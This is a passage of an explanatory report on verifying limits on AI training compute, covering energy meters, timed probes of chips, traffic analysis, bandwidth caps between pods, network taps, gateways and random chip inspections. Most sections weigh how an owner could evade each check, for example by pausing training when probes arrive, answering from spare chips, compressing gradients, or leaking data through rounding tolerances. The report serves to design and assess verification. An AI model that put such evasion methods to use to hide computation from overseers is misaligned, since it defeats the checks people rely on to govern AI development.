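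Cheating runs passed when the declared work took up 10, 15 and 21.6 percent of capacity. They hid work worth 19, 29 and 41 percent of capacity respectively, almost twice as much as they declared. The worst case for this kind of meter on an A100 is therefore between 41 and 116 percent of capacity. Above about 24 percent declared work, the cheating run no longer fitted into the ten seconds at the speeds the team achieved, so a verifier who knows how long the work really takes could tighten the limit.

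The attack is less useful to an owner than 0.41 suggests. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about as much as multiplying zeros, which trains nothing. The declared work also had to run on data that took unusually little energy to process. In the team's comparison, random numbers meant to resemble those in a real model took about as much energy as the pattern designed to flip every bit. An owner whose declared work is answering paying customers would probably have little energy to divert, but one who invents the declared work, such as an evaluation nobody needs, can choose whatever data takes the least energy.

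### What further checks buy

The verifier can tighten the bound by learning more about the declared work or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the information and assumptions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | Worst-case β | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | A separate check that the declared work ran |
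| Observes the chip's clock and where its data is stored | No figure | A method that nobody can deploy yet |
| Re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 | A close match between its chips and the owner's |
| Assumes that hidden work costs as much as a real model's | 0.071 | The owner not hiding anything cheaper |
| Rules out the overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 | The chip holding its data in memory throughout |

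Re-running the declared work helps the verifier most. The verifier uses the same data as the owner, so the owner can no longer claim that low-energy data needed a lot of energy. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the two sets of chips. Four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, which by itself would put β between 0.29 and 0.32. Allowing for a slightly larger gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation gives 0.34. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, chosen to represent chips from different manufacturers, would give about 0.54.

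Clock speed is the bigger problem, because a chip running at a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage and uses more energy per operation. The team estimate that β stays at about 1 even after a re-run unless the verifier knows the clock speed the owner used. An antenna beside the rack might be able to measure it, because circuits radiate at the frequency at which they switch, but nobody has shown that this works well enough for verification.

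Re-running also requires the owner to keep the declared data and let the verifier process it. For a company serving the public, that data includes customers' private text, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of it. Kimpson later tested a less demanding approach, comparing a board's current with recordings of its declared work. This can show that undeclared work ran, but not how much.

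The next two rows depend on assumptions about the owner. To estimate how much energy useful hidden work needs, the team ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in 8-bit format on real text. Two versions of the layer used at least 2.53 and 3.16 picojoules per operation, about five and six times the 0.51 picojoules used to multiply zeros. These are more sensible estimates for hidden training, but they come from only two configurations, and the team do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

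The order of the rows affects how much each one seems to contribute. Putting 2.53 into the formula without re-running anything gives a worst case of about 0.40. A verifier willing to assume that hidden work is useful therefore gains nearly as much from that assumption alone as from re-running the declared work, and doesn't need to see any of the owner's data. Combining the two lowers β to 0.071.

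Uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70 percent of the final β of 0.059. A trusted direct measurement of the overhead would cut β to 0.030. Metering a whole building would increase the uncertainty, because the meter would also record cooling and power conversion losses. Under the last row's assumptions, each extra 10 watts of uncertainty per chip adds about 0.013 to β.

These differences are large enough to matter for a compute threshold. Heim and colleagues describe a 90-day run of 10^26 operations on 60,000 H100 chips, which would take about 30 days at full peak speed. If the A100 results held for a site of that size, an energy total with β at 0.34 could not exclude a hidden run of 10^26 operations that finished in about three months. With β at 0.059, the hidden run would need about 17 months.

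Nobody has tested whether the results carry over. They all come from single chips of one model, and the energy readings are from the chips' own counters, which the team treated as trustworthy laboratory instruments. In a building, the owner can also choose how to divide declared work among thousands of chips, loading some fully and leaving others with spare capacity. The team describe a precise bound for many chips as an open question.

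### Can the extra energy of training be hidden?

Rahman and Tajdari call energy an "involuntary witness" to training because training takes three times as much energy per token as inference. They speculate that the energy measurements in their classifier will become more important as evaders learn to defeat the other measurements.

This does not contradict the bound of 1.16, because the two claims concern different situations. Rahman and Tajdari compare training and inference on the same number of tokens, with everything else equal. The bound applies when a verifier has an energy total and a declaration but does not know how many tokens the chip processed in all.

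Suppose a chip's owner declares that it read 1,000 tokens of customers' prompts, and the verifier knows only that each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, the measured range. If one unit is the energy needed to read one token at 1 picojoule per operation, the verifier has to accept any total up to 2,190 units. If each operation used 1.10 picojoules, reading the prompts took 1,100 units, which leaves 1,090 for hidden training. Training takes three times as much energy per token, or 3.3 units, so the owner could train on about 330 tokens without exceeding the limit. Training on 1,000 tokens would take another 3,300 units and would be obvious.

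Each token of training takes three times as many operations as a token of inference, so the owner can hide only a third as many tokens of training. β already includes this effect because it counts operations. For an adapter method such as LoRA, the multiple is closer to two because the chip can skip the gradients of the weights it is not changing.

The threefold ratio also holds only when inference means reading text. Memory speed limits text generation, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains, so generating a token uses a different amount of energy from reading one. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that each generated token used about 1.72 joules in its measurements, and that reading the prompt added almost nothing. Training processes a whole passage at once, much as reading does. If generating a token takes more than three times as much energy as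 reading one, training on a passage uses less energy than generating a passage of the same length. Whether that happens depends on the model and on how many customers the server handles together, so a verifier who knows only the number of tokens served would not know how much energy to expect.

Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. These measurements are useful for describing ordinary behaviour, but nobody there was choosing number formats or data to make training use less energy. None of the 20 families of disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's own study did this either, so the success of their energy measurements against those disguises does not establish how well the measurements would work against an owner who did.

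A site's total energy use limits how much computation it can have done. On the A100 figures, 10^26 operations need at least 14 gigawatt-hours if the chips only multiply zeros, and about 70 at the energy per operation measured for a real model's layer. A site of A100s that used less than 14 gigawatt-hours in total therefore cannot have done a run of that size, however its owner disguised it. For comparison, 60,000 chips drawing 700 watts each would use about 91 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Newer chips need less energy per operation, so the verifier would have to measure the minimum again for each generation.

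A similar calculation could help find chips that an owner has not declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use. The ambiguity in energy per operation affects this check too, because the expected draw depends on what the chips are doing. The verifier could reduce that ambiguity by asking the owner to run an agreed job on every declared chip at once, which would make it much harder to explain away the extra power drawn by hidden servers.

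## Timed probes of a chip's speed and memory

A chip doing hidden work has less speed and memory to spare. A verifier can look for the shortfall by sending the chip a task of known size and timing the answer. This requires only a connection to the machine, without counters or sensors.

Monfared and colleagues published the main study of this idea, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, in February 2026. They consider the case most favourable to a cheating owner, in which the verifier can trust neither the computer nor its GPU. Researchers have already broken several of the protected areas that chip makers offer as a safeguard.

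Each task contains a fresh random number, so the owner cannot prepare answers in advance or replay old ones. The verifier checks that the answer is correct and records how long it took. After many rounds, it compares the average time with the longest time it would expect from a chip with the required capacity free. Three of the four tasks in the study use computing power, and the fourth occupies memory.

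### A task that more hardware cannot speed up

A verifiable delay function is a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another. In the version that Monfared and colleagues use, the chip squares a starting number g, divides by a very large number N, keeps the remainder, and squares that. After T steps it reaches

y = g^(2^T) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N.

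With N = 77 and a starting number of 4, four squarings give 16, 25, 9 and 4. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that the powers of 4 repeat every 15 steps. Four squarings raise 4 to the power 16, one more than 15, so they can tell that the answer is 4 without doing the squarings. For a real N, hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the two factors. But whoever chose N could know them, so the verifier has to make sure that the owner did not choose it. The chip also returns a short proof that lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the squarings.

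Extra cores let a chip run more chains at once but don't speed up any single chain. If the verifier sends enough chains to fill the chip, any other program takes cores away from them and the batch finishes late. The researchers ran batches of 128 or 256 chains, each about a million steps long, on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip. The times varied little between batches, grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, and shifted when a language model was running on the same chip.

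The size of the shift depended on which parts of the chip the model used. Delay functions run on the chip's general-purpose cores, but AI training relies mostly on the Tensor Cores, so this probe could underestimate a training run.

### Puzzles solved by guessing

Cryptocurrency miners compete to solve proof-of-work puzzles. To solve one, a chip has to find an input whose hash, a scrambled number computed from the input, falls below a target. The chip can only guess, so the number of solutions it finds per second indicates how fast it can guess. Monfared and colleagues used a hash function called Argon2, which needs about a megabyte of memory for each guess, so thousands of simultaneous guesses occupy the chip's memory as well as its cores.

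The T4 took longer to produce solutions while running a small language model that used 2 gigabytes of memory, and longer still with a model that used 9 gigabytes.

Luck makes any single solution time a poor guide, because the times vary as widely as their average. The verifier therefore adds up the times for n solutions and accepts a total of up to

χ² / (2λ) + n × t₀.

Here λ is the number of solutions per second that the verifier requires, t₀ is the network delay, and χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the verifier requires the chip's full speed, accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate and can ignore the network delay. With 20 solutions, roughly the fewest that the researchers recommend, a chip passes if it takes up to 1.39 times the expected total time. A chip that diverts 29 percent of its speed to other work would pass about half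 the time. With 300 solutions, the limit falls to 1.10 times the expected total time, and a chip that diverts 9 percent of its speed would pass about half the time.

A verifier can require full speed only from a chip that is supposed to be idle. If the verifier requires only 60 percent of full speed, the owner can use the other 40 percent for anything, including training.

### Matrix multiplication

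To test the Tensor Cores directly, Monfared and colleagues had the chip multiply two matrices instead of calculating a hash. On an H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so one product takes about 70 trillion operations.

The verifier can check a product C = A × B without redoing the multiplication. It picks a random list r of zeros and ones, computes A × (B × r) and C × r, and compares the two. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it passes all five rounds used in the study at most 1 time in 32. The five rounds take about 1/2,000 as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

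Rounding complicates the check, because an honest chip's answer may differ in the last digits. The verifier can tolerate small differences or have the chip use exact whole-number arithmetic. Exact arithmetic looks safer because the puzzle hashes the whole product. With a tolerance, the owner could alter the last digits of one product and count each version as a new guess.

Larger language models running on the same H100 slowed the matrix puzzle more, as the researchers expected of programs competing for the same cores.

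### Data that has to stay in memory

In the memory test, the verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data that the owner cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sends a new random number, and the chip must return a hash of that number combined with the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the computer's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a much slower connection.

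Monfared and colleagues stored 60 gigabytes on an H100 and took 550 measurements. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in ordinary memory. The two sets of times were easy to tell apart, and they remained distinguishable when the test ran remotely and when the chip had read through the data just beforehand.

The researchers then ran language models at the same time as the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the remaining memory, so part of the test data spilled into ordinary memory and the answers were noticeably slower. Moving less data should cause a shorter delay. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, moving 6 of the 60 gigabytes would add only about 35 milliseconds, which normal network delays might hide.

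The memory test also shows only that the data is present. The chip's cores can still run anything that fits in the remaining memory, which is about 20 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte H100. That leaves room to train a model of at most 2.5 billion weights, if each weight, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages take two bytes apiece. An owner could train a larger model by spreading it over more chips, but the chips would then have to exchange more data.

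### What the probes cost an honest owner

The researchers ran each probe for ten minutes while a language model was generating text, and compared power, memory use and the model's speed.

| Probe | Mainly competes for | Chip used in the timing tests | Burden on permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay function | General-purpose cores | T4 | More power, some memory, slower text generation |
| Guessing puzzle | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | More power, more memory, slower text generation |
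| Matrix puzzle | Tensor Cores | H100 | More power, some memory, slower text generation |
| Memory test | Memory | H100 | 60 gigabytes of memory, almost no power or lost speed |

The memory test places little burden on a chip's owner only if the permitted model fits in memory alongside the test data. An honest company serving a large model could not set aside three quarters of each chip's memory for the test.

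### Pausing, throttling and interleaving

Monfared and colleagues did not try to evade their own probes. Rahman and Tajdari tested padding, throttling and interleaving only against counters, so how well these disguises would work against probes has to be inferred.

An owner can see when a task arrives, so it could pause training, answer at full speed and resume, losing only the time the answer takes. Occasional tests of computing power would therefore catch only careless owners. The verifier can prevent such pauses by sending tasks continuously, but this uses up capacity that honest owners want.

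The memory test does not have this weakness, because pausing a program does not bring the data back. The owner could still remove the data straight after answering and restore it before the next challenge. In the study, the wait before each challenge was equally likely to be any length up to 120 seconds. An owner who removed the data for ten seconds after every answer would run a 1-in-12 risk each time of being challenged while it was missing. With about 60 challenges an hour, the chance of getting through an hour without being caught would be about one in 185. Making a challenge equally likely at every moment, with the same average wait, would raise the risk from 8 to 15 percent each time, although the researchers saw no practical advantage in other ways of timing the challenges.

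Throttling the hidden training reduces the delay it causes, but also makes it take longer. At 9 percent of the chip's speed, a 90-day run would take about 1,000 days. The owner would still fail half the tests of 300 solutions at that level, so it would probably have to slow the training further.

An owner could also throttle the chip while the verifier measures its normal speed, then run it faster later and use the extra speed for undeclared work. To prevent this, the verifier would have to measure the top speed on its own chip.

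Padding a training run does little to hide it from timed probes. Useless work delays the chip's answers further, and idle gaps reduce the average delay only by reducing the amount of training. Alternating training with inference doesn't shorten the delay either, but it gives the owner an innocent explanation for it.

### Answering from another chip

The owner may also use a spare chip to complete the tasks sent to the one that is training. Relaying a task within a building would probably add less than a millisecond, too little to notice beside a 350-millisecond gap. Another GPU could finish the tasks in time, though ordinary processors would struggle to because the tasks need so much memory and parallel computation.

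To rule out other types of GPU, Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on rounding. Different types of GPU add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly in the last digits. The chip has to mix these digits into the test data before computing its answer. Without the fingerprint, a B200 might substitute for H100s, since its 192 gigabytes of memory can hold the test data of three. The researchers do not claim that the fingerprint is secure. Two H100s produce the same one, and the researchers accept an answer from an identical chip.

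This is a serious gap for a rule on training, since large owners have thousands of identical chips. If the verifier tests one chip at a time, a few spares could pass the tests for a whole cluster. If it gives every chip different data and challenges them all at once, the owner needs a spare for each chip that is training. An owner with that many undeclared chips could train on them, so the verifier would be better off looking for hidden chips.

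### Probes that run on the owner's hardware

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* objects that schemes like this one, unlike external meters, run their probes on the owner's own untrusted hardware.

Monfared and colleagues start from the same fact. They describe their probes as statistical indicators and do not claim to prove that any computation ran correctly. Rahman and Tajdari give some support to this position by writing that the signals stay informative when a verifier cannot rely on the counters, but they did not test the signals.

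The objection matters more for some answers than for others. No software can make a chip exceed its physical speed, so a fast, correct answer is good evidence that some chip had free capacity, provided the owner knows no faster way to do the task. It gives no evidence of which chip answered or what any chip did between tasks. A slow answer has many possible causes, including an overheating chip or a congested network.

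*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier design, gets a stronger result by making more trust assumptions. It sends an A100 a program that computes a checksum of its own code. The program must be as fast as possible and use every core, so that any tampering either spoils the checksum or causes a noticeable delay. For example, a tampered program that needs more registers (the chip's fastest storage) than are available has to use slower memory, where each access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. A correct and timely checksum shows that the program is running unaltered, and the verifier can then set up an encrypted channel to it.

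Ivanov and colleagues assume that the GPU's hardware is genuine, that the verifier knows its exact model and clock speed, and that the timing program runs in a protected area of the same computer. A rival state that owns the building could violate all three assumptions. On machines with several GPUs, they run the check on the fastest one so that no other chip can answer sooner, but an identical chip could answer just as fast.

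### Busy chips that are not training

In every contention test that Monfared and colleagues report, the probes ran beside a language model doing inference, never beside training. For a verifier enforcing a rule on training, every slow answer those models caused would have been a false alarm.

The probes measure how much of a chip is in use, and inference can use as much as training. The matrix puzzle comes closest to distinguishing the two, but reading prompts during inference also keeps the Tensor Cores busy. Combining the probes wouldn't help, because serving a large model can keep the cores busy and fill the memory at the same time.

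A verifier could avoid the problem by probing chips that the owner declares idle, where any substantial delay needs an explanation. The study leaves alarm thresholds to later work and does not measure false-alarm or detection rates. The verifier can use its formula to choose a false-alarm rate between 1 and 10 percent per test. At 1 percent, one round of tests on 60,000 idle chips would wrongly flag about 600. Most of these errors would come from luck in guessing, which is independent between tests, so only about six honest chips would fail twice in a row. Chips that fail repeatedly because of heat or a poor network connection would still need a visit.

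## Traffic between chips

Traffic between chips distinguishes training from inference better than a timed probe does, because chips that train a model together have to share far more data than chips that serve one. A chip busy with inference responds to a timed probe as slowly as one busy with training.

### What training chips have to exchange

Developers divide a large training run among chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch, and then combines its gradients with those of every other group. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications between chips, which requires so much communication that developers usually confine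 it to the chips inside one machine.

Scher and Thiergart estimated the traffic from the published details of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Most of its training used groups of 128 H100 chips, and a step took about 6.2 seconds. In each step, every group had to send a gradient for each weight and receive the averages. At two bytes per weight, that is about 810 gigabytes each way per step, or 131 gigabytes a second.

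A group serving the same model receives and sends only text. Each token fits in 17 bits, so a group reading prompts at the speed Meta reported would receive about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less than it would in training.

The contrast holds only for traffic between groups, because chips that share a large model within a group need fast links for inference too. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) argues that slow links limit how efficiently chips can process prompts in large batches, and proposes fast optical links that would join more than 1,152 chips. Fast links within a group are therefore poor evidence of training, and the groups that honest owners want are getting bigger.

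### Recognising a job from network records

Cloud companies already use this traffic to diagnose slow training runs. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run since October 2024 on a production training platform whose operator cannot inspect its customers' code. Network switches copy part of each packet to a separate server, which records the start time, duration and size of each transfer and which machines took part.

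The system first groups the chips into jobs by linking any two that exchange data. Within each job, it uses the gaps between transfers to find the boundaries between training steps. Pipeline transfers between two chips are all the same size, while gradient exchanges come in several sizes, so the system can tell how the tenant divided the work. Each step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, which the system uses to time the run.

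The system used one minute of records to group every job correctly and identify how each one divided its work. Its reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent. The jobs were real, but the platform was for training, so the system never had to distinguish training from inference, and no tenant was trying to mislead it.

An owner trying to disguise training could send filler traffic during the computing phase to hide the bursts, compress the gradients to shrink them, or exchange results less often to make them rarer. Filler would use network capacity that is otherwise idle, so it might slow training very little, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure this. Filler would not hide which machines work together, because the grouping step links any chips that communicate. Extra traffic can therefore make two jobs look like one, but it can't split a single job into separate groups.

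The counter study by Rahman and Tajdari did include four deliberate disguises for training across several chips. Two mixed training with other work, and one of these also staggered the traffic between chips over time. The others trained on small amounts of data as it arrived or updated the weights less often. In held-out tests, the detector missed at most 0.4 percent of this training, compared with an average of 6.2 percent for the 14 single-chip disguises designed without knowledge of the detector. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the difference to the traffic between chips, which an evader must also imitate. Their counters register that traffic only indirectly, so the result is better evidence that training across several chips is hard to disguise than that the traffic exposes it.

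### Limiting the bandwidth between groups

A verifier could use the difference in volume without recording any traffic. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with ordinary fast links inside each pod and only 1 megabit per second between pods. That would be enough for text going in and out but far too little for gradients.

The owner would install networking equipment with a physical switch between the slow and fast settings. Inspectors would check the cables and the switch during random visits, and security cameras would monitor them between visits. The verifier would learn how the chips are connected but nothing about the code, weights or data, so owners should find the arrangement easier to accept.

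Scher and Thiergart base the limit of 0.125 megabytes a second on a guess about how much an owner could reduce traffic between chips. They start from the 131 gigabytes a second of ordinary training and suppose that the owner exchanges gradients 100 times less often and compresses each exchange 100-fold, which cuts the traffic to about 13 megabytes a second. One published method had compressed gradients 117-fold in fine-tuning by sending only some of them and storing each in fewer bits. Under the limit, even a run with traffic this low would take about 100 times as long.

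The same savings shrink the gap between training and serving from 1.5 million to about 150, and the gap also depends on server speed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use 2,000 tokens a second per chip as a worst case for a large inference cluster in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They add that chatbot services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. The following comparison applies these assumptions to a pod of 128 chips.

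| Work done by the pod | Traffic in the busier direction, megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the 405-billion-weight model | 131,000 |
| Fast text generation, each token in its wrapper | 51 |
| The same training with rarer, compressed exchanges | 13 |
| Fast text generation, tokens only | 0.54 |
| Proposed limit | 0.125 |
| Reading prompts at the speed Meta reported | 0.085 |

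A pod sending wrapped tokens would use more bandwidth than an economical training run, so the owner would have to add the wrapper outside the pod. Even bare tokens would use about four times the bandwidth limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, which would bring a fast server under the limit. Serving images or video would remain difficult, and they suggest keeping that work in separate pods under closer supervision.

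Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often helps an owner stay under the limit, and the verifier can respond only by lowering the limit to the point where it begins to obstruct serving. Filler traffic doesn't help the owner, because it counts toward the same limit.

An owner might instead try pipeline parallelism, which sends activations rather than gradients between pods. In an example by Scher and Thiergart, an owner claims to be serving customers from 128 pods while training a very deep model across all of them. If each token's activation is 5,000 two-byte numbers, the limit allows 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the activations 100-fold raises that to 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama 3.1 405B was trained.

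A single pod has no such restriction. If 10^26 operations take 60,000 H100s 90 days, as estimated, a pod of 128 would need over a century to perform them and more than 11 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25. A pod of 1,152 would reach the European threshold in about 15 months. Larger inference pods would therefore weaken the limit even if the links between pods stayed slow.

At 1 megabit a second, loading the 405-billion-weight model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would briefly allow fast links, perhaps once every 48 hours. An owner could use that time to combine the results of separate pods. At Meta's pace, each pod would take nearly 28,000 training steps between these exchanges, many times more than in any of the low-communication experiments they cite. The verifier would also have to rule out hidden connections. A radio about as fast as a 5G phone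 could carry enough data for some forms of distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Scher and Thiergart think the equipment they propose could be ready in under two years, but they describe their numbers as illustrative and did not test the equipment or the effect on real inference or training. Developers also increasingly train models on text that other models generate. If generating that text came to take most of the computing, the limit would slow only the small remainder.

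### Training that needs less traffic

Developers have good reasons to reduce communication between chips even when they aren't evading monitors. When all chips exchange gradients at every step, one broken chip can stop the whole run, and distant data centres cannot easily work together.

DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2024, gives each group of chips, called a learner, its own copy of the model and its own data. Each learner trains alone for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. The learners then compare notes by averaging how far each has moved:

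Δ = average over all learners of (weights at the last exchange − weights now).

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared model, which then goes back to the learners. Total traffic between learners falls by a factor of H, but each exchange still happens in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, which spreads the traffic over time. A detector that looked for large, regular exchanges between groups would find neither the expected size nor the expected timing.

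*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that learners keep pace with each other. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever learners are ready while the rest continue training. In the paper's experiments, eight learners exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps.

The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Its training used about 100 times less bandwidth between learners. These were real training runs on roughly a thousand chips, but the reliability results came from simulated failures. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, the new method spent 88 percent of its time on useful work,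 compared with 58 percent for ordinary training.

The method also works over long distances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion weights was trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, using 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training. A verifier who measured only a few gigabits per second between two data centres could not conclude that they were working separately.

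These results undermine a generous limit much more than a strict one. A learner with 9 billion weights at two bytes each must send 18 gigabytes in a full exchange, which would take 40 hours at 1 megabit a second and 18 seconds at 8 gigabits a second. Compression would shorten both times. The strict limit would fail only if learners could train alone for much longer between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart cite a model with 150 million weights that tolerated 500 steps between exchanges, while one with 1.1 billion did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps. The 24 steps in the newer work don't show that larger models need more frequent exchanges, because Douillard and colleagues were trying to make training survive hardware failures, not to find the longest workable gap.

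Communication inside a learner hardly changes, because each learner is a smaller version of a conventional run and its chips still exchange gradients at every step. A verifier with access to the links between those chips would still find the pattern of training, although each learner would look like a separate, smaller job.

### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

An owner can alter the volume and timing of traffic without changing what the chips compute. A network tap could instead copy the data itself, and the verifier could check whether the declared work would have produced it. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work.

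The two sides first agree on a tap design and inspect the devices. The taps then record random samples of what enters and leaves the chips, including the kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to compute. Sampling is necessary because recording everything on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Later, the verifier runs some of the recorded kernels on their recorded inputs, using chips that both sides have secured, and compares the outputs with the recording. Finally, the verifier must establish that the kernels together make up the declared program and nothing else.

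Baker and colleagues call this final analysis an unsolved problem. Re-running a kernel confirms what it did, but may not show whether it was part of a training run, because permitted jobs can use many of the same matrix multiplications.

The protocol is more demanding for both sides than a bandwidth limit. The owner has to let devices handle its most valuable data and provide decryption keys if the chips encrypt their traffic, although the keys and data need not leave chips that the owner supervises. The verifier has to trust that the taps are intact, that the chips used for re-running behave correctly and that no traffic bypasses the taps. Taps between individual chips would record the most, but they would have to handle terabytes a second on proprietary connections that manufacturers build into the hardware. Taps between servers are more practical but miss everything that happens inside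 a server.

Re-running the declared program and comparing the data is harder to fool than classifying traffic by its pattern. A classifier accepts any traffic that looks enough like inference, so an owner can cut gradients into small packets and send them at irregular times. Those packets would still contain numbers that a re-run of the declared inference doesn't produce. Any filler would also have to exactly match what the declared program generates. Compression helps only if it makes the hidden data small enough to pass as the rounding differences that a re-run has to tolerate.

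The owner also can't know which records the verifier will pick. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an owner who misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was. Hidden training would be harder to detect if the chips exchanged results less often, because it would produce fewer records. If it produced only one record in 100,000, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 3 percent chance of finding it, and the verifier would need about 300,000 checks for a 95 percent chance.

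Some attacks use a misleading declaration that still matches the recorded traffic. An owner might declare a program that only appears to compute, such as one that reads finished answers from its input data, and use the time saved for training. When the verifier re-ran the program, the results would match. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check the code for the expected structure and ask for intermediate results, which are hard to produce without doing the work. An owner might also declare the same job many times, so the verifier would check for duplicates. It is unknown how many other attacks of this kind exist, and researchers have tested only some of the defences, in limited experiments on records of training.

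### A tap on the building's outside links

The design by Cankaya and colleagues covers the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, not the links between chips. It is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of hidden training out of the building, but it does not stop the training itself.

All outside traffic would pass through a gateway. The gateway overwrites the parts of each outgoing packet that could hold a hidden message, such as arbitrary numbers in its header, with random values that the owner and the verifier both help to generate. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. It then computes a hash of the contents, which would change if the contents did, and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the owner keeps the original data. When the verifier later picks a hash, the owner must supply the matching data to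 a secure facility, where both the match and the declared computation can be checked.

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of the relevant signals, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave and the verifier can confirm that nobody altered them. Both sides still depend on physical monitoring of the building, because the gateway is useless if data can leave by another route.

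Even if the gateway works as intended, an owner could hide data in the small variations that a re-run has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

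The remedy is to make inference give exactly the same results when it is re-run. Cankaya and colleagues note that it already does so when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that keeps results the same when the grouping changes. The owner would have to log the hardware, software and grouping for every job.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, though other researchers have built comparable packet-cleaning devices that run at full speed. The design leaves incoming traffic almost unrestricted. An owner could disguise questions to a hidden model inside the building as ordinary customer requests and smuggle out short answers, which would need only a tiny fraction of the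 bandwidth required to remove the model.

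## Splitting a run across chips, sites and providers

Each probe, meter or tap records only what passes through it, so an owner could split a training run across chips, cloud companies or buildings until no single instrument records enough to raise suspicion. To detect such a run, the verifier has to link the pieces, which requires random sampling, shared records and a reliable list of who has which chips.

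### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Shavit proposed a way to find a hidden run by inspecting a small share of an owner's chips. When many chips train a model together, each holds a piece of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would briefly stop the work, copy those weights to storage that the owner keeps, and log a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

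An inspector who later reads the log can ask the owner for the weights that match each hash. The owner must also supply a transcript of the training that produced them, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector re-runs a few short stretches of that training on chips both sides trust and checks that the results are close to those in the transcript. A genuine transcript shows how large the run was. Making the chip look less busy does not help the owner, because the log records hashes of the model's weights.

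The inspector would also compare the chip's serial number with a central directory and look for signs of tampering. Owners who do not want foreign inspectors in the building could send the chosen servers to a neutral site.

One logged snapshot from the hidden run is enough to expose it, so the verifier needs to inspect only a small sample of chips. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips, the verifier inspects 20 at random every four weeks, and every chip in the hidden run has logged at least one snapshot. If the run used a share q of the chips, one round of s inspections (here, s = 20) has a 1 − (1 − q)^s chance of catching it, the same formula as for sampled traffic records.

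A run on 1,000 chips for four weeks has q = 0.1, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. If the owner did the same work in one week on 4,000 chips, q would rise to 0.4 and the chance of escaping detection would be about 1 in 27,000.

A chip that trains for only a week might not log a snapshot at all, which seems to give the owner a reason to spread the work thinly. Shavit proved that it doesn't help. If snapshots come at random at an average rate of f per day, a chip that trains for t days logs at least one with probability 1 − e^(−f × t). A run that needs W chip-days uses W/t of the owner's C chips, so the chance of catching it is

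1 − (1 − (W / (C × t)) × (1 − e^(−f × t)))^s.

Halving t doubles the number of chips in the run but cuts each chip's chance of holding a snapshot by less than half, so more chips hold evidence. The run produces the same total number of snapshots however the owner divides it, and spreading it out means fewer chips hold duplicates. The same is true if the owner uses one group of chips for the first half of the run and another group for the second.

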